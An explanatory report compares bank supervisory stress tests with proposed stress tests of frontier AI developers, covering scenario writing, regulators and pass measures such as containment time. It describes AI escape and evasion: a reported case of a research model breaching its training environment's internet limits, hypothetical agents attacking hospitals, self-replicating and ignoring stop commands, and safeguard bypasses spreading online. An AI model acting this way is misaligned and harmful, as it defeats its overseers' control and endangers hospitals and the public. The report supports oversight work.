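# Stress Tests for Frontier AI Developers and Deployers

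## What is a supervisory stress test, and how would one for AI differ from a model evaluation?

In a supervisory stress test, a public authority describes a severe hypothetical event and judges whether a firm would withstand it. American bank regulators made the practice famous in 2009, during the financial crisis, and authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and elsewhere now run similar tests on their large banks. Policy researchers and some regulators have proposed stress tests for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) and for the organisations that use those models in their own products or operations (deployers). The proposals draw heavily on bank stress tests, so this section describes those first.

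### The parts of a bank stress test

Banks stress-tested themselves long before regulators began testing them. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision from 2009 to 2017, explains in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024) that these internal tests covered a single firm and concentrated on the market risk of its trading positions. In a supervisory stress test, the regulator puts many large banks through the same exercise at the same time.

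A supervisory stress test begins with a scenario that someone other than the bank's own managers has fixed in advance. For banks this is usually a recession, which the regulator specifies in numbers. The usual standard is "severe but plausible", meaning much worse than anyone expects, but not so extreme that a reasonable person could dismiss it as impossible. In the American test for 2026, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58% (Federal Reserve, *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*, 2026).

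A model then turns the scenario into losses. "Model" here means a set of statistical relationships, such as the share of credit card borrowers who stop paying when unemployment reaches 10%, not an AI system. The model also estimates income, because a bank keeps earning interest and fees in a recession, and those earnings offset part of the losses. Ordinary capital rules instead give each type of asset a fixed risk weight based on past experience, so a mortgage counts the same whether or not house prices are about to collapse. For 2026, the models projected more than $708 billion of losses across 32 banks, and the Federal Reserve (2026) attributed roughly $200 billion of that to credit cards and $160 billion to business loans.

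A stress test also has a pass line, the result that the firm must reach under the scenario. For banks, it is a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which shrinks first when loans go bad. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. American rules require common equity, the purest form of capital, to be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. In the 2026 scenario, the 32 banks' combined ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, well above the minimum.

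If a bank does poorly, the regulator makes it hold more capital, which the bank usually does by keeping profits that it would otherwise have paid to shareholders. This is why bankers care about the results. Associated Press' *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual 'stress test'* (2026) reports that banks typically wait for the results before announcing dividends, and JPMorgan Chase raised its dividend and announced $50 billion of share repurchases shortly after the 2026 release.

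The last part of a supervisory stress test is disclosure. Greg Feldberg's *Stress Testing* (2024), testimony to a committee of Congress, distinguishes between publishing outputs (how each bank did) and inputs (the models that produced the results). The Federal Reserve publishes much of both, and is now revising its models after public comment. Anyone can look up a particular bank's result. In 2026, results ranged from 6.7% for First Citizens to 32.2% for Charles Schwab, according to Reuters' *Banken bestehen laut US-Notenbank Stresstest problemlos*.

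### The 2009 exercise

By early 2009 the largest American banks had lost about $400 billion in six quarters. All of them still reported capital above the legal minimum, but investors no longer believed that meeting the minimum was much evidence of a bank's health. In a speech called *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Ben Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, attributed the problem partly to uncertainty. Investors expected heavy losses, and they also thought the range of possible losses was unusually wide. The programme named in the speech's title was the regulators' response.

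The 2009 stress test covered the 19 American bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. Regulators wrote two scenarios. The baseline averaged three published forecasts. In the "more adverse" scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and grew by only 0.5% in 2010, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, compared with 8.8% in the baseline, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and another 7% in 2010.

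The Federal Reserve's design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), states that the scenario was not a worst case. It estimates from forecasters' errors since the late 1970s that there was about a 10% chance of unemployment in 2010 being as high as the scenario assumed. It adds that forecasters' own stated uncertainty implied about a 15% chance of both growth as low and unemployment as high as in the scenario.

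Each bank then estimated its own losses and income under both scenarios. The regulators' team of more than 150 examiners, economists and analysts spent ten weeks checking these estimates for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, and Bernanke said their conversations with managers led to numerous corrections. Examiners adjusted loss rates where they disagreed with a bank's reasoning, and compared the banks with one another. Finally, they ran their own statistical models on loan data that the banks had supplied in a standard format. Tarullo calls the method "fairly rudimentary" by today's standards. In the current American test, the Federal Reserve's models produce the official result, rather than the banks' models.

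The regulators published the results on 7 May 2009 in a second Federal Reserve paper (2009), also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. Projected losses in the adverse scenario were $599 billion over two years. The projected loss rate on loans, 9.1%, was higher than American commercial banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including the Great Depression. To pass, a bank had to end 2010, after these losses, with a broad measure of capital equal to at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and common equity equal to at least 4%. Nine banks passed, and the other ten were short by a total of $185 billion, based on their December 2008 balance sheets. By May, asset sales, share conversions and better earnings than the scenario assumed had covered about $110 billion of this, leaving $75 billion to raise.

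A bank can have a large projected loss and still pass a stress test, because the result also depends on how much capital it starts with. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase had similar projected losses, $104.7 billion and $97.4 billion, but JPMorgan started with $87 billion of common equity and Citigroup with $22.9 billion. JPMorgan needed no more capital, while Citigroup needed $92.6 billion on the December figures. Citigroup covered nearly all of that by converting other kinds of capital into common equity and by similar steps, leaving a gap of $5.5 billion in May.

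The ten banks with a capital shortfall had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. By November, according to the Dallas Fed (2009), they had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion.

### Why anyone believed the results

Publishing findings for each bank was unusual for a bank regulator. Examiners normally keep their findings confidential, because news that a bank is weak can start a run that makes it fail. A regulator that publishes results therefore has an obvious temptation to write an easy scenario and announce that the banks are sound.

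The law professor Kathryn Judge argues in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that public money removed regulators' temptation to avoid finding bad news. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise funds from investors. Judge considers this backstop critical to the test's rigour and credibility, because regulators shy away from public tests that might expose weakness unless they can contain the fallout. Bernanke said publicly at the time that the Treasury would supply capital to any of the 19 banks that needed it, as a bridge to private money.

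Tarullo records that only one of the ten banks, the car-finance company GMAC, had to take government money because it could not raise enough in the market. This fits Judge's argument, because a guarantee that everyone believes may never have to pay out. It would also fit if markets were recovering anyway. Tarullo allows for some of both, since the release of the results coincided with better sentiment about banks and reinforced it. The government had also guaranteed a large part of the banks' borrowing by then. One episode cannot separate these causes, but Judge's point about the regulators' incentives does not depend on which mattered most. It applies to any field in which the examiner would have to deal with the consequences of a bad result, and a regulator of AI developers would need a plan for what happens when one of them fails.

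### From a stress result to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve said in 2009 that the extra capital was a one-off, but Congress made stress tests of large banks annual in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. For some years the Federal Reserve used the results to approve or reject each bank's plans for paying its shareholders. Its rule *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) then made the results part of each bank's capital requirement, as a stress capital buffer.

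Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of common equity, a ratio of 12%. Under the scenario, its losses, net of income, reduce its equity by $6 billion. Its ratio falls to 6% at its lowest point, above the 4.5% minimum, so the bank passes.

The buffer equals the size of the fall, which is six percentage points. A bank that would lose six points in a severe recession, and must still have 4.5% at the lowest point, is required to hold at least 4.5 + 6 = 10.5% in ordinary times. This bank has 12%, so it holds $1.5 billion more than it needs and could pay that much to shareholders. If its ratio fell to 10%, it would still be far above the legal minimum but below its total requirement, and automatic restrictions on dividends, share repurchases and discretionary bonuses would apply, as the trade publication Funds Society explains.

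The example leaves out planned dividends, the surcharge on the largest and most complex banks, and the minimum buffer. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2025), the buffer is never less than 2.5%, so a bank whose ratio fell by only one point would still need 7%. The Federal Reserve has also proposed averaging the falls from the last two years, so that the buffer varies less from year to year. A bank whose ratio fell by four points last year and six this year would then have a buffer of five points.

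Six points is a large fall by recent standards. S&P Global (2026) put Citigroup's fall at 2.9 points in 2026, down from 3.2 the year before. The 2026 results will not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Federal Reserve has frozen the buffers until 2027 while it reworks its models.

### A scenario is not a probability

All of this answers one sort of question: would the bank withstand this recession? It is easy to hear in the answer something else, namely that the bank is unlikely to fail. The two are connected, but only loosely, and a little notation shows how. Write *s* for a possible course of events. Then, adding up over every course of events that might occur,

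P(failure) = Σ P(*s*) × P(failure | *s*)

A stress test fixes a single *s* and addresses the last term, the chance of failure given that *s* happens. It does not estimate P(*s*), the chance that *s* happens, and it leaves out every other *s* in the sum.

Two banks can both pass the recession scenario even if one is ten times as likely to fail as the other. Suppose a sharp rise in interest rates comes once in 20 years and would bankrupt the first bank, while only a catastrophe that comes once in 200 years would bankrupt the second. Their annual chances of failure are about 5% and 0.5%. Similarly, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage giants that failed in 2008, had been passing the stress test that Congress prescribed for them.

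A probabilistic risk estimate is an attempt to add up the likelihood and severity of all possible events, or at least those that contribute most to the total, so it requires a historical record. The Federal Reserve could put rough odds on its 2009 scenario because it had three decades of forecasts to compare with what the economy did, and house prices going back to 1900. Without such a record, the odds are mostly guesswork, but an authority can still describe an event and test whether a firm is ready for it. This is a large part of the appeal of stress tests for AI, where the events that worry people most have few or no precedents.

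### Testing a company and testing a model

The usual way to test for danger from AI is a model evaluation, which examines what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might give a model software with a known security flaw and see whether it can write code to exploit it. They might also check whether the model helps a user who claims to want a poison, or whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

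A stress test in the banking sense would examine the company. The regulator would assume the dangerous event, just as a bank regulator assumes 10% unemployment without trying to show that it is coming. Suppose copies of a developer's model, working on a customer's behalf, have started breaking into hospital networks late on a Saturday night. Whether the model would really do this is a question for evaluators, while the stress test would examine how the company responds. Staff would have to notice the attack, and someone on duty would need the authority to cut off one or all paying customers without waiting for Monday. The shutdown would also have to work on copies running on other firms' computers. A natural measure would be the containment time, from the start of the harmful event to the moment the model or its agents stop. Other scenarios would test the company's security (a thief has an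 employee's password and is trying to steal the model) or its safeguards (a method of getting round the model's refusals is spreading online).

If two companies run exactly the same model, a model evaluation gives the same result for both. But the first company may have engineers on call around the clock who have practised shutting the model down, while the second has only an email address that someone checks on weekdays. Only a test of the companies would reveal that difference. Conversely, a company could have excellent security and be able to shut its model down quickly, but the model could be far more dangerous than anyone there realises. A stress test based on last year's assumptions about what models can do would miss that danger.

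Neither test replaces the other, and stress tests would rely on evaluations particularly when deciding which scenarios are plausible. In 2009, supervisors used the forecasting record for this. Evaluations are the closest equivalent for AI. A scenario in which a model breaks into a hospital network unaided may be premature if no current model can do so, but it is reasonable if several can.

AI researchers also use "stress test" to mean adversarial testing, in which they give a model hostile or unusual inputs to see where it fails. This is a kind of model evaluation, and a developer could run it on its model for months without anyone examining the developer itself.

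The analogy with banks is also limited. A bank test works well because every loss, from unpaid credit cards to falling share prices, can be measured by its effect on the bank's capital ratio. Bernanke acknowledged that the 2009 exercise left out risks that don't fit this approach so well, including operational risk, the danger that a firm's own people, systems or procedures fail. He told the banks to cover those risks in their own tests. An AI stress test would deal almost entirely with operational risk. No single ratio captures good security, alert staff and a working off-switch, and there is no century of loss data from which to build a model of how a scenario would affect the company. The regulator would have to watch the company respond to the scenario, or judge its evidence that it could.

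## Who has proposed stress tests for AI developers, and who would write the scenarios?

Few people have worked out in detail how a stress test of an AI developer would run. Scholars of stress tests mention technology companies briefly, usually as a field where the method might also be used. People who have proposed regulations for frontier developers, including the heads of two such companies, mostly recommend model evaluations and leave out prescribed scenarios.

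### Stress tests as an analogy

In *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), the law professor Rory Van Loo makes a broad case for using stress tests outside banking. He defines a stress test as any simulation that puts an organisation under extreme conditions to find out where it fails. By that definition, American regulators already require many stress tests. Large airports, for instance, must hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years.

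Van Loo thinks a private company is a good candidate for stress tests if its failure could do great harm to society and most of the losses would fall on others, because the company then has too little reason to prepare. Frontier developers seem to fit. A company whose model helped someone release a dangerous virus could lose everything it owns and still pay for only a small part of the damage.

He does not take the idea much further. He discusses technology companies for about two pages, mostly on hackers and supply chains, and the article predates ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the article he suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, might require stress tests of online platforms. He does not say what the scenarios would be or what would count as passing.

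Van Loo also acknowledges that a legal requirement might add little, because companies already have good reasons to defend themselves against hackers and many test their defences voluntarily. He replies that strong incentives have not always been enough, and that a government programme could spread the cost of writing good scenarios across many companies. The cost argument is weaker for frontier AI, where only a handful of developers would share the cost, but it would be stronger for tests of deployers, of which there are many thousands.

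Judge wrote her study of bank stress tests for a Microsoft programme on AI testing, which began in December 2024 with experts from eight fields, including aviation and nuclear energy. In a typical test, she writes, the regulator supplies the scenario, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator's own model estimates the result. An AI regulator could copy the first two steps but not the third, because it would lack loss data.

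Microsoft's overview of the eight studies, including Judge's, draws lessons for AI but proposes no stress test of AI companies. It groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity as fields in which regulators may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. This is only partly true of banks, because an American bank's result also sets part of its capital requirement. An AI stress test that followed Microsoft's description would therefore have milder consequences for companies than the American test has for banks.

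Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports that British members of parliament also called for AI stress tests, but for banks that use AI.

### Why test the company?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulators should oversee the large companies that build the most powerful AI models, rather than only evaluate the models. Proposals for AI laws usually regulate either models, for example by putting duties on anyone who trains a model above a certain size, or uses, such as AI in hiring. American law has long regulated banks and insurers at the company level, and their risky products also change quickly.

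They argue in part that the model is becoming a poor thing to regulate, because what an AI system can do depends increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. Rules that select models by size also become outdated. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Computing gets cheaper over time, so critics expected the bill to cover quite ordinary models before long, and its sponsors added a second condition, that the model had cost at least $100 million.

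Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that some dangers do not belong to any particular model matters more for stress tests. A foreign government could steal a developer's unpublished research methods, or an employee could sabotage the systems that control its models. No evaluation of a model would reveal whether the company could prevent either. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want regulation to cover the developer's procedures and activities as a whole, including those unrelated to the properties of a model.

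They describe a kind of law under which a regulator could run stress tests, but they do not propose them, because they take no position on what exactly the law should require. The law would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed some level. They count between five and ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, or downloaded one that its developer had published for anyone to run. Stress tests of the large developers would not help much in that case. Even a developer that passed every test could not switch off other people's copies of a model it had already published. Tests of hospitals, or of the cloud companies that rent out computers, might do more good.

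### Plans for an AI regulator

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to create a framework for the secure deployment of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Under the order, agencies would develop a classified process for benchmarking models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the arrangement as formally voluntary. Because benchmarks evaluate models, this process would not test the company itself.

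Eight days later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much stronger powers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI systems, and wanted the government to stop dangerous models as it stops unsafe aircraft from taking off. The audits would cover biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems and the automation of AI research. Amodei would let the government block a model only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

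His company's proposal combines the two approaches that Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The tests would still be of models. Anthropic (2026) lists the federal government's functions as testing covered models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators, and related reporting.

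OpenAI had published its own framework shortly before. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed it and found that OpenAI had specified the legal structure, especially the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. A stress test would also need all three.

Later in June, the government restricted two Anthropic models without agreed procedures for doing so. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around a safeguard on Fable 5, and the Commerce Department put export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious, but it had to disable both models worldwide and restored them only after two weeks of negotiation, according to TechCentral. The company complained that there had been no rules or protocol for the talks.

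Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and overseen by the government. Developers would share their models with the new body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a developer would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States.

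The tests in this plan would cover cybersecurity and biological threats, attempts by a model to get round its safeguards, and signs of deception. The standards body would update them perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write tests that developers had never seen. The plan has no scenarios. Hassabis also lists measures that companies ought to have, such as strong internal security and vetted staff, but the standards body would only encourage them.

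Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear what the regulator would test.

The proposal closest to bank supervision comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would cover companies that train models with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would have to publish a safety framework that says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of danger. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and check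 both the model and the company's conduct.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has also written *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how this would work. In it, ten to twelve examiners work inside an invented company called Unicorn AI, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. They can read its internal test results and the records of who raised which concern with whom. If an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, they can notice and ask why. A separate team from a national laboratory tests each new model, without its safeguards, before the company may use it internally and again before release. The team has 30 days and uses tests the company has not seen.

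The story includes no stress test. The examiners read and ask questions, the evaluators test the model, and nobody asks Unicorn's staff to respond to an imaginary emergency. One sentence of the blueprint could even hinder stress tests, because it bases all standards on model capabilities and operational conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities". The sentence is presumably meant to stop a regulator from imposing costs on a company because of what some future model might do.

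Only some stress test scenarios assume that a model has a particular capability. In the scenario where a thief has an employee's password, the models need not do anything unusual, and the examiners would be looking at the company's conduct. A regulator working under this blueprint could probably run that scenario straight away. The scenario where a model breaks into hospital networks assumes that it can, so the regulator might have to wait for an evaluation to show this first.

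### Who should write the scenarios?

The requirements for writing a scenario are in tension with one another. Whoever writes it needs to understand how AI companies fail, be independent of both the companies and the politicians in office, have access to confidential information, and be able to rewrite the scenario quickly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise and would let them contribute to standards, but insists that the government write them. The argument for this is even stronger for scenarios, because a company that writes its own will tend to choose emergencies it has prepared for, perhaps without meaning to. Its staff may also find it awkward to write a scenario in which their chief executive makes the wrong decision. The EU Code of Practice nevertheless has providers write their own systemic risk scenarios.

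Insiders should write the scenarios for reverse stress tests, in which a firm starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre that covers financial stability, wants bank supervisors to use reverse stress tests more, and recommends that supervisors and banks run their own tests at the same time. If only two engineers at an AI company could shut down a model, and they shared a flat, an outsider might never guess it, but an insider asked to explain how a shutdown could fail might think of it quickly.

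An industry-funded standards body could afford experts that a government agency could not. Hassabis says it would need substantial funding to attract the best technical people and pay for computing. The worry is that developers would be paying their own examiner. Before 2008, the banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit rating agencies to assess those securities, and the agencies rated many of them as far safer than they were.

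The body's design could reduce this problem. TechCentral reports that independent experts would hold a majority on Hassabis's board. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants private auditors to eventually share the work of examining developers. It would have developers pay into a fund that the regulator controls, and would cap how much of an auditor's income can come from any one developer. A standards body could adopt similar rules. But Hassabis's body would also depend on developers' willingness to follow its rules, because it would start without penalties for breaking them. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has noted that comparable international bodies worked because members who broke the rules faced real penalties.

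A government agency does not depend on developers for money, but it may depend on the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. An official with that much discretion could write an impossible scenario for a company the administration disliked and an easy one for a company it favoured.

Central banks offer a partial solution to this. The Federal Reserve pays its own costs, so Congress cannot threaten its budget every year, and its governors serve terms of up to 14 years. The regulator that tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was in a weaker position, because Congress controlled its annual budget and had outlined its stress test in a 1992 law, and the two companies lobbied Congress heavily. Updates to the test were slow, which helps explain why they kept passing it.

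European experience supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A regulatory agency without the powers of a central bank ran the early EU-wide tests. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a rescue by October. The European Central Bank (ECB) took a leading role in 2014, and investors found that round more convincing. But the ECB also inspected the banks' loans in detail that year, a step the earlier tests lacked, so the improvement may have come more from better information than from independence. For AI, this suggests that a regulator would need access to the companies as well as a secure budget.

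Resident examiners would have the best access. They could find out what an unreleased model can do, who holds the shutdown credentials and which security projects are late. An author without that access would have to guess at these things, and might write a scenario that the company's systems make impossible. But examiners who spend years in a company's offices may come to see things its way. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating them and restricting moves between the regulator and the companies.

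If 12 teams each wrote a scenario for their own company, it would also be hard to tell from the results which company was best prepared. The Federal Reserve has supervisors inside the large banks, but staff in Washington write one scenario for all of them. An AI regulator could likewise have a central team write the common scenario and have supervisors inside each company fill in the details, such as which of the company's models is involved and which cloud companies run it. This arrangement has the most support from experience in banking, and it could sit inside a new agency or a standards body.

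David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, worries that an aviation-style regulator would be slow. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his prediction of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", which he thinks would handicap the United States against China. The objection is serious for any regime that tests each model before release. It is weaker against a stress test of the company, which a regulator could run once a year while releases continued as usual. But models would queue again if the regulator required a recent pass before every release.

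How quickly scenarios can be updated also depends on how much of them the law specifies. Updating a scenario written into the statute, as it partly was for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, can take years. If the statute only requires the regulator to write severe but plausible scenarios, the regulator can write a new one in weeks.

Van Loo proposes that agencies create a post for a strategist or futurist, who would write scenarios for exercises of both the agency and the companies it oversees. The post would need to be senior, with a research team from several disciplines, because people tend to avoid thinking about unlikely disasters and their superiors tend to ignore those who do. He also wants an outsider, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to oversee agencies' tests of their own readiness. He argues that agencies left to themselves often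 design exercises that hide their failings. An AI regulator would have a similar temptation, since it might be reluctant to write a scenario in which a model it had cleared for release caused a disaster.

### What a scenario has to contain

A scenario needs more detail than "a model attacks some hospitals," because two companies could read that differently and both claim to have passed. The invented attack below shows the details the writer would have to settle.

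| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At 11 p.m. on a Saturday, copies of a developer's model that a delivery company uses to maintain its software start breaking into hospital networks. |
| Actors | The delivery company, whose technical staff have gone home; two cloud companies that run the copies; the hospitals; a reporter who phones at 2 a.m. No human is directing the attack. |
| Assumed capabilities | The model can exploit published software flaws without help and can rent new servers. It cannot break into the developer's own systems. |
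| Timeline | If the developer does nothing, one hospital loses access to its records by midnight, five by 3 a.m. and 20 by 8 a.m. The exercise ends after 48 hours. |
| What the company may not assume | That its monitoring software raises the alarm, that the delivery company answers the phone, that the model obeys an instruction to stop, or that the head of security is awake. |

The regulator would have to decide whether to tell the company about the trigger. Bank supervisors never face this question, because every bank notices a recession. A developer might not notice that one customer's copies of its model have started attacking hospitals, and noticing is a large part of what the regulator wants to test. If the regulator tells the company about the attack at the start, the measured containment time leaves out the hours the company would have taken to discover it.

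A developer cannot always stop its model alone, so a scenario may need other actors. If two cloud companies run copies of the model, they have to take part in the test or someone has to play them. Whoever writes the scenario must decide how quickly the companies respond and whether they accept the developer's word that the emergency is real.

The assumed capabilities are the most contentious part of a scenario. A cautious writer would include only what evaluators have seen a released model do. That would satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation's rule about hypothetical capabilities, but the scenario might assume much less than the company's internal models can already do. A writer with access to unreleased models could use results from those models instead. Assuming capabilities somewhat beyond those of any existing model would make the test more useful for the coming year, but the writer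 would need some evidence that such capabilities were likely. The rate at which evaluation scores have risen could provide that evidence, though that record is much shorter than the one behind the 2009 bank scenario.

A scenario's length and time steps should suit the event it describes. The Systemic Risk Centre recommends three years in quarterly steps for banks, partly because banks report their accounts every quarter. The hospital scenario needs steps of minutes or hours, because a company with a one-hour limit for containment cannot show that it met the limit if the next update comes the following day. A scenario about the theft of a model might need to cover several weeks, because a careful thief would copy the model slowly.

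Events in the AI scenario also have to change with what the company does. A bank supervisor can write out the whole path of unemployment beforehand because no single bank's actions change the course of a recession. But if the AI developer cuts off the delivery company's account at 1 a.m., the attack should slow down, and the scenario writer needs rules for how much. Otherwise the examiners have to improvise, and two companies that make the same decision could get different results.

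The last row stops a company from passing the test by making optimistic assumptions. Bank supervisors have faced the same problem. A bank might claim that it would preserve capital in a recession by cutting its dividend, so the American buffer adds a year of planned dividends to the losses. Aviation regulators are stricter and set the emergency themselves. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a full cabin of passengers and crew can get out in 90 seconds in the dark, using no more than half of the emergency exits.

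A scenario writer can make the test too severe. If the monitoring fails, the staff are unreachable, the cloud companies refuse to help and the model resists every command, no company could pass, and the scenario is no longer plausible. The aviation evacuation rule, by contrast, blocks half the exits but lets the manufacturer use the rest.

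## What would a developer have to show in order to pass?

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, so a regulator with a complete script for the hospital attack would still have to decide what to measure and what result would count as a pass.

OpenAI has suggested a common measure, but for a different purpose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set level. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between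 laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure would describe only the model, so it could help a regulator choose which developers to test, but not decide whether one had passed.

A regulator would probably need several measures. The main candidates are the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards, the time the developer needs to stop a model, the strongest thief its security can resist, the money it has available to pay for damage, and a written argument for safety that still holds after the scenario happens.

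### Effort needed to get round the safeguards

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the British research centre GovAI, describes five practices that developers use against misuse such as weapons development and cyberattacks. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model further, monitor how people use it, restrict access, and evaluate the model before release.

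A regulator could test how well these practices work together by hiring people to defeat them. It might give ten specialists two weeks, about 800 hours in total, to make the model complete a set of forbidden tasks. The developer would pass if nobody succeeded.

The result would depend heavily on the specialists. A better team, or the same team with a better AI assistant, might need only 80 hours. Effort also falls sharply after the first success, because the first attacker may work for months and then publish the method for others to copy. If the scenario assumes a method is already spreading online, the 800 hours no longer matter, and the regulator would have to measure how quickly the company noticed the breach and repaired the safeguard.

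The type of account testers use also affects the result. If the company normally bans suspicious customers after a few attempts, testers whose accounts it cannot ban will find the model easier to misuse than a real attacker would. Testers with ordinary accounts, however, may spend much of the two weeks replacing banned ones.

An agreed measure of the effort needed to get around a safeguard could still settle some arguments. For example, knowing how long it would have taken an ordinary attacker might have narrowed the dispute between Anthropic and the government over Fable 5.

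### Containment time

Containment time is easier to express as a number, and OpenAI has set itself targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of its most important security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't.

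A real incident soon tested the company's ability to do this. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models found a gap in the internet restrictions of a training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, so containment took nearly three hours in total.

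An invented example shows how a regulator might turn such times into a pass line. Suppose that 600 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) start attacking outside computers. Each takes two unauthorised actions an hour, and the developer needs 120 minutes to stop them all.

Unauthorised actions = agents × actions per agent per hour × hours

600 × 2 × 2 = 2,400

If the pass line is 500 actions, the developer fails. Together the agents take 1,200 actions an hour, or 20 a minute, so to pass, the developer would have to stop them within 500 ÷ 20 = 25 minutes. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

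| Change to the example | Actions if the last agent stops after 120 minutes | Latest time to stop the last agent and pass |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,400 | 25 minutes |
| 1,200 agents | 4,800 | 12.5 minutes |
| One action per agent per hour | 1,200 | 50 minutes |
| The number of agents doubles every 30 minutes | about 13,000 | about 20 minutes |
| Pass line of 1,000 actions | 2,400 | 50 minutes |
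| The developer stops half the agents after 10 minutes | 1,300 | 40 minutes |

The regulator makes most of these assumptions, so it can decide the result before the test begins. A company that needs 40 minutes to stop everything at once fails in the original example, but would pass if the regulator assumed that each agent acts half as often. The starting number of 600 is at least realistic, since roughly 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators could estimate how often an agent acts by watching similar models in a closed environment. The figure of 500 is arbitrary, and a real regulator would have to justify it by the damage the actions do, whereas the example counts a failed password guess and the deletion of a hospital's records as one action each.

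If agents can start new copies of themselves, slow companies suffer far more than fast ones. If the agents double every half hour, the damage after two hours is more than five times as large, but the time allowed is only about five minutes shorter. A regulator unsure how fast agents might spread could therefore still set a reasonable time limit for a company it expected to act within half an hour.

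In the last row of the table, a developer quickly stops half the agents and takes 40 minutes to stop the rest, but the agents take only 500 actions. This developer would fail a 25-minute limit, while a limit on damage would reward its better response. A time limit is easier to check, however, because an examiner needs only a clock and does not have to estimate what the agents would have done.

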